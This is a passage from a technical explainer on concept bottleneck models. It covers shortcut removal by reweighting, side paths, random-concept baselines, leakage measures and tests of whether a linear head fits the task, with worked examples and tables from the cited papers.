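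2. **Reweight.** Shuffle the class labels to make a copy of the data in which the removed concepts and the class are unrelated. Train a small classifier to tell this copy from the real data. If it gives an image a probability η of coming from the copy, the image counts η / (1 − η) times in retraining.
3. **Augment.** Blend pictures of the removed concepts into some images, mostly those with low weights, and keep their class labels. A waterbird on a lake might get a faint overlay of bamboo.

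In one user's session, waterbirds on land received an average weight of 7.1 and waterbirds on water 0.6. Waterbirds on land were only 5% of all waterbirds, but these weights gave them about 39% of the waterbird class's total weight. The encoder stayed frozen, so only the linear head needed retraining.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original head | 63.5% | 25.8% |
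| Remove only | 61.2% | 13.9% |
| Remove, then retrain normally | 66.9% | 33.2% |
| Remove, then retrain with reweighting | 80.0% | 55.6% |
| Remove, then retrain with CBDebug | 73.6% | 51.9% |

Removal alone lowered accuracy on the worst group. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that the head had relied on the shortcut and given useful concepts too little weight to predict well without it. The shift in class scores described above may also have contributed. When GPT-3.5 chose the concepts to remove from a classifier of blonde and dark hair, average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 19.9%. This is far below chance for two classes, as one would expect if removal had pushed most faces toward the rarer label.

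Normal retraining helped less than reweighting because the shortcut still worked on the training images. The original head had used "beach", "harbor" and "lake" for waterbirds. After removal and normal retraining, "water" appeared among the five most important concepts for waterbirds and "bamboo" among those for landbirds. The students had seen only the concepts the head was using, roughly 10 to 30 out of hundreds, so it makes sense to check the unused concepts for substitutes before retraining. After CBDebug, the top five concepts for each class all described parts of birds.

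CBDebug's worst-group accuracy varied a lot between sessions, with a standard deviation of 16 points. Reweighting alone did slightly better on Waterbirds, but at telling cats from dogs, CBDebug reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.3%, compared with 87.3% for reweighting and 84.5% for the original head. Fixing the shortcut can also lower average accuracy. On hair color, again with GPT-3.5 choosing the concepts, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered the average from 76.2% to 68.7%. The method also treats a concept as wrong for every class, so it can't handle one that is wrong for only some of them.

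Retraining the encoder as well as the head can take much longer. Hu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead estimate the retrained model from the slope and curvature of the training loss. Their method relies on the head being linear, because deleting a concept from a linear head gives the same output as setting its score to 0. After they removed ten random concepts from a bird model, their estimate had an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 0.779, compared with 0.781 for full retraining. The estimate took 0.6 minutes and full retraining took 87. But the method approximates normal retraining on the remaining concepts, so it should be just as prone to replacing "lake" with "water".

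### Side paths around the concepts

Some models add a path from the input to the label that bypasses the concepts, which recovers accuracy when the concept list is incomplete. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call their version PCBM-h. They first fit the concept head and freeze it, then fit a second linear layer on the network's unnamed features:

class score = score from the concepts + score from the unnamed features

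The second layer learns whatever helps correct the concept head's errors. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it raised accuracy from 52.0% to 68.0%, close to the original network's 70.1%. Adding this layer leaves the concept weights unchanged, but they no longer account for the whole class score. If someone sets the weight of "dog" for "table" to zero, the second layer's unnamed features can still respond to the dog and raise the score for "table".

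| Experiment | Model | Before editing | After editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known fault, prune and normalize | Concepts only | 65.6% | 75.0% |
| Known fault, prune and normalize | With side path | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| Volunteers' choices | Concepts only | 62.0% | 71.9% |
| Volunteers' choices | With side path | 64.2% | 73.6% |

In the experiment with a known fault, the edit gained about nine points without the side path and six with it. In the volunteers' experiment, the two gains were nearly equal. The difference may be due to the concept lists, which were not the same in the two experiments, because a list that covers the task better leaves less for the side path to learn. How much a side path weakens an edit therefore has to be measured for each model.

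Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, propose the Sidechannel Independence Score to measure reliance on the side path. The score is the share of inputs for which the model predicts the same class when the side path no longer depends on the input. They found that models trained only for accuracy rely heavily on their side paths, and that penalizing disagreement between the two predictions during training reduces this reliance. Anyone who edits the model should recompute the score afterward, because weakening the concept head can increase the side path's influence on predictions.

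In a related check, *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) replaces either the concepts or the side path's information with random values and measures how far accuracy falls.

Developers can also limit the side path during training. The model in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) is trained with the whole side path randomly switched off, which encourages it to use the concepts where they suffice. Users can then switch the path off and get predictions from concepts alone. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a model that responds well to corrected concepts despite its side path. This is weak evidence that pruning will work, because correcting a concept score supplies true information about one image, whereas pruning a weight is meant to stop the model from using some information at all.

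Refitting the side path after an edit can bring back the reliance the edit removed. If every table in the training photographs still appears with a dog, the edited concept head will make more errors on tables, and the side path can reduce those errors by learning to recognise the dog.

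## Checking that the concepts mean what their names say

Pruning the concept "dog" from the class "table" helps only if the score called "dog" tracks dogs. The head can't be used to check this, because its inputs are columns of numbers and a developer adds the names. Some common designs would be just as accurate if the concepts had any other names.

### Two linear layers that multiply into one

In many recent models, the encoder is a frozen image network followed by one linear layer. The network turns the image into a list of unnamed features, z, and the layer computes each concept score as a weighted sum of those features. If W_c is the layer's table of weights and W_F is the head's, the class scores (leaving out the biases) are

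W_F (W_c z) = (W_F W_c) z

The product W_F W_c is a single weight matrix with one row per class and one column per feature. The path from features to label is therefore an ordinary linear classifier, and the concepts are one of many ways to split it into two steps.

Suppose an image has only two features, and an ordinary classifier scores "gull" as 2z_1 + z_2, so its weights are (2, 1). A developer inserts two concepts with the arbitrary directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first concept score is z_1 + z_2 and the second is z_1 − z_2. To reproduce the original classifier, the head needs weights a and b with

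a × (1, 1) + b × (1, −1) = (2, 1)

This means a + b = 2 and a − b = 1, so a = 1.5 and b = 0.5. For a photograph with features (0.6, 0.2), the original class score is 1.4. The concept scores are 0.8 and 0.4, so their contributions are 1.2 and 0.2, which also add up to 1.4.

If the developer names the two directions "webbed feet" and "white head", the table seems to show that webbed feet have three times the weight of a white head. Renaming them "inheritance" and "lawsuit" changes neither the weights nor the accuracy. Any other two directions would also work, as long as they aren't parallel. For example, (3, 1) and (1, 1) give weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Parallel directions such as (1, 1) and (2, 2) fail because every combination of them is a multiple of (1, 1).

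The contributions still add up exactly, and corrections still change the class score by the predicted amount, so checking these properties can't reveal the problem. The collapse doesn't prove the names are wrong either. A linear layer may well have learned a good direction for webbed feet, which would make the weight of 1.5 informative, but the model's accuracy would be the same if it hadn't.

### How many random concepts are enough

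Srivastava and colleagues proved how closely a head on random concepts can match an ordinary classifier. Their theorem assumes d features and k concepts, with every entry of every concept's direction drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Let w be the weights of any linear classifier for one class. E(k) is the average squared difference between that classifier's score and the closest score that a linear head on the k random concepts can produce. Then

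E(k) ≤ λ_max × (1 − k/d) × ‖w‖² if k < d

E(k) = 0 if k ≥ d

Here λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The bound falls linearly with the number of concepts, and the error is zero once there are as many concepts as features.

The result holds because a head can produce only weighted sums of its k directions, so it can match the part of w that lies in their span but not the rest. To measure the rest, we can choose coordinate axes so that the first k span the same space. Since the directions are random, w points in a random direction relative to these axes, and each of the d coordinates holds ‖w‖²/d of its squared length on average. The head misses d − k of these coordinates, so the missing part has an average squared length of (1 − k/d) × ‖w‖². This part changes the class score by an amount whose variance is at most λ_max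 times the part's squared length, and the bias corrects any constant difference. Once k reaches d, random directions almost certainly span the whole space, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) did in two dimensions.

Real models often have more concepts than features. The ImageNet model of Oikarinen and colleagues computes 4,505 concepts from 2,048 features, so a dense head could reproduce any linear classifier on those features even if the concepts were random.

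The theorem applies to a head that can use every concept. A sparse head can combine only a few directions per class, so a low NEC (the average number of nonzero weights per class) should make random concepts fail. The team tested this at an NEC of 5 by comparing random concepts with Oikarinen and colleagues' label-free model and with their own VLG-CBM. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes.

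| Task | Image network | Random concepts | Label-free model | VLG-CBM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet | CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| Birds | CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| Birds | ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

In the first four rows, random concepts do worse than both models, as intended. In the last row, they beat the label-free model by 15 percentage points. The ResNet-18 in that row was already trained to classify the same bird dataset, so its features separate the species well, and about five random mixtures of those features are often enough to identify a species. CLIP was not trained to classify these birds, and random concepts reached only 25.4% with it.

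Accuracy at a low NEC therefore depends heavily on what the image network has already learned. The gap between the model and random concepts on the same network is more informative. On birds, VLG-CBM beats random concepts by 35 points with CLIP but by only 7 with ResNet-18, and the ResNet-18 lead shrinks to 2.4 points when averaged over NECs from 5 to 30. Even a wide gap doesn't prove that the concepts mean what their names say, because concept labels that reveal the class can raise accuracy whatever the concepts are called, as De Santis and colleagues showed by testing VLG-CBM with random words.

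### Bird features, Roman law and random strings

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, call the collapse of two linear layers the "linearity problem" and demonstrate it with absurd concept lists. One list was 2,500 random strings of lowercase letters, and another came from the Wikipedia article on Roman law. With either list, a linear model classified more than 85% of images correctly on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. With the Roman law list, the top five concepts for one image were "jurisprudentes", "fifth", "record", "links" and "handle".

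The team then made the encoder nonlinear by putting a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, between two linear layers, so the encoder and head could no longer be multiplied into one matrix. The team trained the encoder to reproduce the similarity scores that SAIL, a model similar to CLIP, gives each image-concept pair. When they replaced concepts written by GPT-3 with random strings, accuracy on ImageNet100 fell by about 25 points. In an otherwise identical model without the ReLU, accuracy hardly changed.

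In the paper's method section, the head is a single linear layer with an elastic-net penalty, and the ReLU is inside the encoder, before the concept scores. The head's weights can therefore be read in the usual way, although the abstract places the nonlinear layer "between concept activations and the classifier", which sounds like a nonlinear head.

The 25-point fall shows that accuracy now depends on the concept list. But the nonlinear model, which reached 85.5% with the GPT-3 concepts, still got about 60% of the images right with random strings, where guessing would give 1%. The similarity between a photograph and a meaningless string still varies with the photograph, so 2,500 such similarities can contain a lot of information about it. A ReLU prevents the exact collapse, but it doesn't make a score called "webbed feet" respond to webbed feet. Tapli and colleagues also trained the head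 to imitate a linear classifier on the unnamed features, which raised accuracy by about three points, and they note that models trained this way need further tests for leakage.

They propose a check on the concept list that a developer can run before training anything:

1. Compute the similarity between each image and each concept, and standardise the results.
2. Keep the 100 highest values for each image and turn them into probabilities with a softmax.
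3. Compute the entropy of these probabilities and average it over the images.

Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. It is at most log 100, about 4.61, and is lower when a few concepts stand out. On ImageNet100 the entropy was 3.66 for the GPT-3 concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. On birds the differences were smaller, with 4.31 for the human-annotated attributes, 4.49 for Roman law and 4.55 for random strings. The check can rule out an unsuitable list, but it can't show that any particular score measures its concept.

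### Four checks on a trained model

Once a model exists, a developer can test it in four ways:

1. Swap in random concepts. Refit the head on the same image network at the same NEC, and compare the accuracy with that of the real concepts.
2. Shuffle the concept labels between training images and retrain the whole model. Accuracy should fall to chance.
3. Replace the concept scores with true values in the finished model. Accuracy should rise, or at least not fall.
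4. Measure how much more the concept scores reveal about the label, and about each other, than the true concept values do.

The first two checks test the training method and don't require human annotation, since you can shuffle CLIP's scores as easily as human labels. The last two test the finished model and require true concept values for a sample of images.

### Shuffling the labels

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports the second check on CIFAR-100. The experiment moved each training image's full set of concept labels to another image chosen at random. This preserves the frequency of every concept and the correlations between concepts, but the labels no longer carry information about the images they are attached to.

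| Model | Accuracy after shuffling |
| --- | --- |
| Label-free model | 65.3% |
| Stochastic model, which represents correlations between concept logits | 5.0% |
| Hard model | 1.0% |
| Latent-class model | 1.0% |

Guessing gives 1% accuracy. The label-free model reached 64.8% with the correct concept labels, so its accuracy didn't depend on whether the concepts matched the images.

The only useful thing an encoder can learn from shuffled labels is how common each concept is. A hard model then gives nearly the same yes/no answers for every image, so its head cannot distinguish the classes. The label-free model passes continuous scores to its head. After training on shuffled targets, its concept layer probably has more or less arbitrary directions. The scores along these directions still vary a little from image to image, and standardising enlarges that variation. This is close to the situation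 in the random-concept theorem.

The result is partly unfair to the label-free model. Oikarinen and colleagues' method includes a filter that drops concepts the layer has failed to learn, but the experiment had to be run without it because it would have removed every concept. The complete method would have caught this extreme case, though the model's accuracy alone would not have revealed it. A developer who uses such a filter should report how many concepts it removes.

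A model can pass the check without losing much accuracy. In the same paper, hard models were less accurate than soft ones by 0.3 points on birds, 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100. The latent-class model also gives its linear head yes/no concepts, and it reached 72.4% on birds, compared with 67.5% for the soft model. It assigns each image to a mixture of typical concept combinations, such as "black all over", so correcting one concept also updates the others. The change in the class score therefore includes more than the corrected concept's own term, and a reader has to add up the changes in all the concepts' terms.

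### Replacing scores with true values

The animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail" shows how true values can expose leakage. Suppose the encoder scores fur at 0.9 and tail at 0.8 for every cat, and the reverse for every dog. The head computes

lead of cat over dog = 10 × fur − 10 × tail

The lead is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, so the model is always right. If a user sees a tail in a photograph of a cat and raises the tail score from 0.8 to its true value of 1, the lead becomes 9 − 10 = −1, and the model classifies the cat as a dog. If the user also raises fur to 1, the lead is 0, which favors neither class, because the model's original accuracy depended entirely on leakage.

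The latent-class paper carried out this check on CIFAR-10, which has 143 concepts, by correcting them in random order:

| Model | No corrections | 10 corrections | 50 corrections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label-free | 86.7% | 85.1% | 77.8% |
| Hard | 86.8% | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| Latent-class | 87.7% | 88.5% | 89.9% |

Results on CIFAR-100 followed the same pattern, and the label-free model's accuracy fell from 64.8% to 61.2% after 50 corrections. However, "present" and "absent" had to be represented in that model by the average score among training images with the same answer. Averaging discards legitimate differences of degree, such as how red a red belly is, as well as any leakage, so leakage may explain only part of the fall. The "true" values also came from CLIP, not from people.

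Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use a more careful version of the check. They fit a new head of the same type on the true concept values, measure its accuracy on true values, and subtract the accuracy of the model's existing head on the same values. The comparison allows for a head that is too simple for the task, since both heads would then do badly.

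Two jointly trained models on 3dshapes, a set of computer-generated pictures of objects, differed only in λ, the weight on the concept error. Both predicted every concept and every label correctly. The gap between the heads was zero with λ at 0.1, but 67 percentage points with λ at 0.01. Concept accuracy, the most obvious thing to check, doesn't reveal this leak because it depends only on which side of 0.5 each score falls, and the leaked information was in how the scores varied on each side.

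Parisini and colleagues regard a fall in accuracy after corrections as a sure sign of leakage, but they don't take a good result as proof that there is none. Replacing a score with its true value erases any extra information the score carried, so a head can do well after corrections and still rely on leaked information when the scores are uncorrected.

The true values may be doubtful too. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the datasets used in 123 papers on concept bottleneck models. The most popular is the bird dataset, used in 72 of them, and the review lists its concept labels as noisy, sometimes missing and partly subjective. The majority vote also gives all photographs of a species the same 112 answers, so entering all the true values effectively gives the head the species, which makes it easy to get good results after many corrections on this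 dataset.

Automatic labels need checking as well. When Srivastava and colleagues compared their object detector with human labels for birds, the detector found 97% of the concepts that the human labels marked as present, but only 72% of its detections agreed with those labels. An encoder trained on such detections may learn something broader than the concept's name suggests.

Synthetic data avoid these doubts. Skirzyński and colleagues generate pictures of fictional robots with nine body features that each take one of two forms, such as a square or round head. A formula chosen by the researcher turns these features into the probability that a robot is a "Glorp" rather than a "Drent". If the formula is a weighted sum passed through a sigmoid, a developer can compare the head's weights with the formula's, which isn't possible with photographs of birds. The comparison tests a training method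 under known conditions, so a model intended for real use still needs checks on its own data.

### Measuring the two kinds of leakage

For the fourth check, Parisini and colleagues define two scores based on mutual information. The mutual information I(a, b) is how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b, and the entropy H(b) is the uncertainty about b before a is known. Let ĉ_i be the predicted score of concept i, c_i its true value and y the label.

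The concepts-task leakage score measures extra information about the label:

CTL_i = max(0, I(ĉ_i, y) / H(y) − I(c_i, y) / H(y))

The interconcept leakage score measures extra information that two concept scores carry about each other:

ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i, ĉ_j) / √(H(ĉ_i) H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i, c_j) / √(H(c_i) H(c_j)))

Both measures range from 0 to 1, and averaging them over concepts or pairs gives one value of each for the model. In the cat and dog example, every animal has a tail, so the true value of "tail" gives no information about the label and I(c_i, y) is 0. The predicted score is always 0.8 for cats and 0.9 for dogs, so it determines the label and I(ĉ_i, y) equals H(y). The concepts-task leakage of "tail" is therefore 1.

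With real data, the developer has to estimate these quantities from a sample. The team used a method based on distances between neighbouring data points. Both scores were close to zero for hard models, as they should be. An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, gave hard models values similar to those of models with substantial leakage.

The researchers also trained models with different amounts of leakage on eight datasets and compared their leakage scores with the gap between heads described above. The correlation for concepts-task leakage was 0.72 on birds and ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 across the datasets. For interconcept leakage, it ranged from 0.41 to 0.86. Both correlations were lowest on skin lesions, where 0.49 means concepts-task leakage accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the gap.

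There is no threshold above which a model counts as leaky, so the scores are most useful for comparing models. Parisini and colleagues conclude that one model leaks more than another if both its scores are clearly higher, or if one is higher and the other about equal. They draw no conclusion if one score is higher and the other lower.

The scores can also miss leakage in two ways. First, each score is computed from one concept or one pair, so it can miss information spread thinly over many concepts. Hundreds of random concepts might each carry little information about the label and still identify it together. The shuffling check covers this case because it measures what the head can do with all the concepts at once. Second, negative differences count as zero, so a concept that the encoder predicts badly can get a leakage score of zero even if the encoder's output for it contains some leaked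 information.

Increasing λ usually reduces leakage in a jointly trained model. In these experiments, leakage fell but levelled off above zero, and λ values above about 10 often made training fail. Passing only yes/no values to an independently trained head removes this kind of leakage by design.

### The case for allowing leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage as a remedy for incomplete concept lists and calls it benign if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency requires the extra part of the representation to contain all the image's information about the label that the true concepts don't provide. Localisation requires each concept's own information to be in the part that a correction overwrites, so that a correction changes only that information.

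The main experiment used bird data with only 22 of the 112 concepts. The first model had a linear head on those 22 concepts and used independent training, which minimises leakage. The second model's linear head also took 500 unnamed activations as input, and its training included an extra loss, the label error after replacing all 22 concept scores with their true values.

| Measure | 22 concepts only | With 500 unnamed activations |
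| --- | --- | --- |
| Label accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept prediction (area under the ROC curve) | 93.9% | 93.7% |

The second model also responded better to corrections. To compare how the two heads used concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga took the five concepts with the largest weights for each species. On average, the two heads shared 4.31 of the five. Two versions of the first model trained from different random starts shared 4.45, so the two heads differed little more than those two versions did. Without the extra loss, the overlap was 2.01.

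Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that common measures give no sign that the leaky model is less interpretable, and that most claims that it is are unfalsifiable because the people making them don't define interpretability. On this view, a model that explains its predictions partly in terms of concepts is still useful, and the alternative is a much less accurate model that explains no more.

Critics can meet the fair objection that their claims are vague by making claims specific enough to test. If a score called "tail" measures only tails, a head shouldn't be able to use it to separate animals that all have tails. If a model's accuracy depends on what its concepts mean, that accuracy should fall to chance when someone shuffles the concept labels. The second prediction failed for the label-free model, whose accuracy stayed above chance. No one has yet tested how often such failures mislead people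 who read the weights.

The overlap in weights is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares the sizes of weights without adjusting for units, and 500 small weights can together contribute more to a class score than five large ones. The 26-point rise in accuracy suggests that the unnamed activations determine many predictions. Keeping only the five largest weights and measuring accuracy again, as Wong and colleagues did, would show how much of the model those weights describe.

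The two sides are partly discussing different designs. Parisini and colleagues worry about a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts, so the model may learn to encode that information in the tumour grade score. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly erase what the model had inferred about the spread. Espinosa Zarlenga's model gives such information separate activations, which avoids this problem if training keeps it there. This is a good reason to put extra information in a visible side path, but when the tumour grade score does contain other information, its weight still can't be read as the weight on tumour grade alone.

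A second paper, co-written by Espinosa Zarlenga, supports the critics. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) accepts that leakage can be benign but proves that the two proposed conditions don't guarantee it. It defines intervention harm as the increase in average label error when someone replaces predicted concept scores with true values and leaves the unnamed activations unchanged.

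For any probability p between 0 and 1/2 and any positive number n, they construct a case in which the encoder gets a concept wrong with probability p and localisation holds exactly. Sufficiency fails only by

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which approaches zero as p does. Correcting the concept nevertheless raises the average squared error by at least n × p. Since n can be as large as one likes, so can the harm. The correction changes how the head combines the concept with the unnamed activations, which can fix some predictions and ruin others. The proof shows that harm is possible, not that it is common.

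Verghese and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, and found that harm was associated with incomplete concept lists, which is also where leakage is most useful. Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss reduced the harm from correcting all the concepts but didn't reliably prevent harm from correcting only some of them. In practice, people usually correct only a few, like the user who fixed the cat's tail but not its fur. The team added a second loss that penalises any increase in label error as corrections accumulate. Using both losses made harm from partial corrections much rarer and smaller without reducing concept or label accuracy. A developer who allows leakage should therefore test the model after one, two and several corrections, as well as after all of them.

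## Testing whether a linear head fits the task

A head that is too simple for its task can cause leakage. When a label depends on the concepts in a way that no weighted sum can express, joint training can lower the label error by distorting the concept scores until a weighted sum works. Parisini and colleagues advise developers to check for such a misspecified head first when designing a model. The check takes little work if true concept values are available.

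### Two heads on the true values

The test doesn't involve the encoder or the images:

1. Fit a linear head to the true concept values of the training examples, with little or no penalty on the weights.
2. Fit a flexible head, such as a small neural network or a set of decision trees, to the same values.
3. Compare the accuracy of the two heads on held-out examples.

| Linear head | Flexible head | Likely meaning |
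| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | Accurate | A linear head fits the task |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | The relation between concepts and label is not linear |
| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | Concepts are missing, or the labels contain errors |

For example, Parisini and colleagues removed two of the five concepts from dSprites, a set of computer-drawn shapes. A small neural network reached 100% accuracy when given the true values of all five concepts, but only 75% when given the remaining three, which lacked information that no change to the head could have recovered.

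The linear head should have a weak penalty, because a sparse head also loses accuracy by ignoring concepts, and the test can't separate that loss from the loss caused by linearity. If the list has only a few yes/no concepts, a lookup table can replace the flexible head. For each combination of concept values, the table gives the most common label in the training data. With enough data, no head can be more accurate. Ten yes/no concepts have 1,024 combinations, so longer lists need a trained head. A flexible head can overfit a small dataset and then do no better than the linear head, even if a linear head doesn't fit the task.

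When all the concepts are yes/no, a gap can only come from interactions between them, because a single yes/no concept has two possible values and a straight line fits any two points. Graded concepts, such as the x-ray findings, can also have nonlinear effects of their own.

A linear head can fit the CUB bird data because every species has one fixed pattern of 112 answers. Suppose we give each species a weight of +1 for every attribute it has, −1 for every attribute it lacks, and a bias of minus the number of attributes it has. Its class score is then minus the number of answers on which a bird differs from the species' pattern. The correct species scores 0 and any species with a different pattern scores −1 or lower, so this head is always right unless two species share a pattern. Parisini and colleagues found near-perfect accuracy for a linear head on the true bird concepts, but this is little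 evidence that a linear head will fit tasks where one class covers several different combinations of concepts.

Such tasks are probably common in text. In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) describe the relation between concepts and species as "fairly linear", but the best head they report for news topics and restaurant reviews was a transformer, a much more flexible network.

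### When there are no true values

Without true concept values, the best substitute is a random sample labelled by hand. Shen and colleagues had three doctoral students label the concepts in a small set of articles and reviews. To test corrections, they chose texts that the model had misclassified, but a comparison of heads needs a random sample because a set of errors doesn't represent the task. With 400 test examples, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large gap between heads.

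A quicker option is to compare the two heads on the encoder's predicted scores, but the result is harder to interpret. Bénard and colleagues did this with CLIP scores, comparing sparse linear heads with their own nonlinear head, which adds up one curve per concept:

| Images | Head | NEC 3 | NEC 5 | NEC 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | Linear | 27.5% | 41.2% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet | Nonlinear | 55.4% | 60.5% | 66.9% |
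| Aerial scenes, 45 classes | Linear | 67.3% | 83.5% | 88.3% |
| Aerial scenes, 45 classes | Nonlinear | 81.6% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Birds | Linear | 29.4% | 44.1% | 64.5% |
| Birds | Nonlinear | 31.8% | 40.4% | 62.6% |

On ImageNet, the gap shrinks from 28 points to 5 as the heads use more concepts. The task hasn't become more linear. A linear head with more concepts can imitate a curve by combining correlated scores, and Bénard and colleagues show how with a simulation. In it, a class score stays at 0 while concept score a is below 0.5, then rises by 10 per unit. A second concept has no effect of its own on the class, but its score b falls from 1 to 0 as a goes from 0 to 0.5, and then stays at 0. Apart from some random noise, this formula reproduces the class score exactly:

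class score = 10a + 5b − 5

At a = 0.25, for instance, b is 0.5 and the formula gives 2.5 + 2.5 − 5 = 0. A linear model using only a explained 80% of the variation in the class score, and one using both concepts explained 94%. The irrelevant concept, b, gets a weight of 5 because a linear function of a alone fits the score badly. Bénard and colleagues also found strange weights in real heads. In a linear head with an NEC of 5 for satellite images, "streetlights and road signs" counted as evidence for the class of seas and lakes.

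Predicted scores can also hide missing concepts. In Mahinpei and colleagues' synthetic task, three concepts only partly determined the label. A head reached 74.5% accuracy on the true concept values but 95.9% on the predicted scores, because those scores carried extra information about the input. A developer with only the predicted scores would have concluded that the concept list was nearly complete.

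Comparing a linear head with a flexible one on predicted concept scores shows whether the flexible head predicts better from those scores, but not whether the concepts themselves are linearly related to the label.

### A misfit that accuracy doesn't reveal

The simplest task that a linear head cannot fit is "exactly one of two concepts". *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) lists this task and counting among those on which linear heads can fail.

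Suppose a model checks photographs of cars at night for a broken headlight. Its concepts are "left headlight lit" and "right headlight lit", and a car is faulty if exactly one headlight is lit. After joint training, the head gives each concept score a weight of 1 and predicts "faulty" if their sum is above 1.3.

| True values | Faulty? | Encoder's scores | Sum of scores | Sum of true values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
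| 0, 0 | No | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | Yes | 1.0, 0.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | Yes | 0.4, 1.0 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | No | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.2 | 2 |

The linear head predicts all four labels correctly from the encoder's scores. With a cutoff of 0.5, all the concepts are correct too. The weights look sensible, since each lit headlight seems to count equally toward a fault.

With the true values, the model gets three of the four labels wrong. It passes cars with one lit headlight, which have a sum of 1, and fails cars with two, which have a sum of 2. Correcting a single score can also cause an error. If a user sees that the last car's left headlight is lit and raises its score from 0.6 to 1, the sum becomes 1.6 and the model labels a sound car faulty.

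No other weights would solve this. Let the weights be w_1 and w_2 and the bias b, and let the head predict "faulty" when the class score is positive. The two faulty cases require

w_1 + b > 0 and w_2 + b > 0

so w_1 + w_2 + 2b must be positive. The two sound cases require

b ≤ 0 and w_1 + w_2 + b ≤ 0

so the same quantity, w_1 + w_2 + 2b, must be zero or negative. Both can't hold. A linear head on the true values can get at most three of the four cases right. If the cases are equally common, its accuracy is at most 75%, compared with 100% for a lookup table. The test from the start of this section would have exposed the problem before anyone trained the encoder.

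Some leakage checks would miss this distortion. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* defines leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor on true concepts. Here both accuracies are 100%, so the measured leakage is zero. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares a linear classifier on the predicted concepts with one on the true concepts. When both use all the concepts, the first reaches 100% accuracy and the second 75%, which reveals the distortion. A linear head's accuracy should therefore be compared with that of the best linear head on the true concepts.

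The example also suggests why stronger concept supervision may not help. With weights of (1, 1), the head is right only if the scores for one lit headlight add up to more than the scores for two. The true sums are 1 and 2, so the encoder has to distort the scores enough to close a gap of 1. Increasing λ, the weight on the concept error in joint training, penalizes this distortion more, but the model must still either distort the concepts or mislabel some cars.

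### Experiments with misspecified heads

Parisini and colleagues tested the effect of a misfit by changing the labels of three synthetic datasets. They started with tasks that a linear head could solve and added terms such as the product of two concepts to the formulas for the labels. They then fitted a linear head to the true concept values:

| Dataset | Original task | With added nonlinear terms |
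| --- | --- | --- |
| TabularToy (tables of numbers, 3 concepts) | 100% | 69% |
| dSprites (drawn shapes, 5 concepts) | 100% | 81% |
| 3dshapes (rendered objects, 6 concepts) | 100% | 86% |

Next, they jointly trained complete models with linear heads on both versions of each task, using low, medium and high values of λ. The model with the misspecified head leaked more in seven of the nine comparisons, by their two leakage scores. High values of λ generally did not make up for the extra leakage.

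The first row of the table is doubtful. As printed, the new TabularToy label is positive when c_1 + c_2 + c_3 − c_1c_2 is at least 2, which happens exactly when the third concept is present along with at least one of the other two. A linear head can represent that rule with weights of 1, 1 and 2 and a cutoff of 3, so it should still reach 100%. Either the formula contains a misprint or the head was poorly trained. The other two datasets give better evidence.

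The original dSprites and 3dshapes formulas also contain products of concepts, yet a linear head solved both tasks perfectly. A classifier only needs to give the correct class the highest score, so a linear head can succeed even when the formula contains a product.

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) compares two heads on the same task, sorting illustrated news articles into four categories. Replacing a jointly trained linear head with an additive one, which has a curve for each concept, left accuracy at about 98%. The average concept error fell by 51%, from 0.220 to 0.107, and leakage about the label fell by 30%. These results fit the idea that training with the linear head had distorted the encoder's scores. They come from a single dataset whose concept labels are similarity scores, so the size of the effect may differ on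 other datasets.

### The unexplained result on x-rays

A poor fit between the linear head and the task might also explain a puzzling result in the original work on concept bottleneck models. Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer head of their x-ray model with a linear one. Before any corrections, the two versions had similar errors in the concepts and in the arthritis grade. But the linear version improved less when they replaced predicted concept scores with true values.

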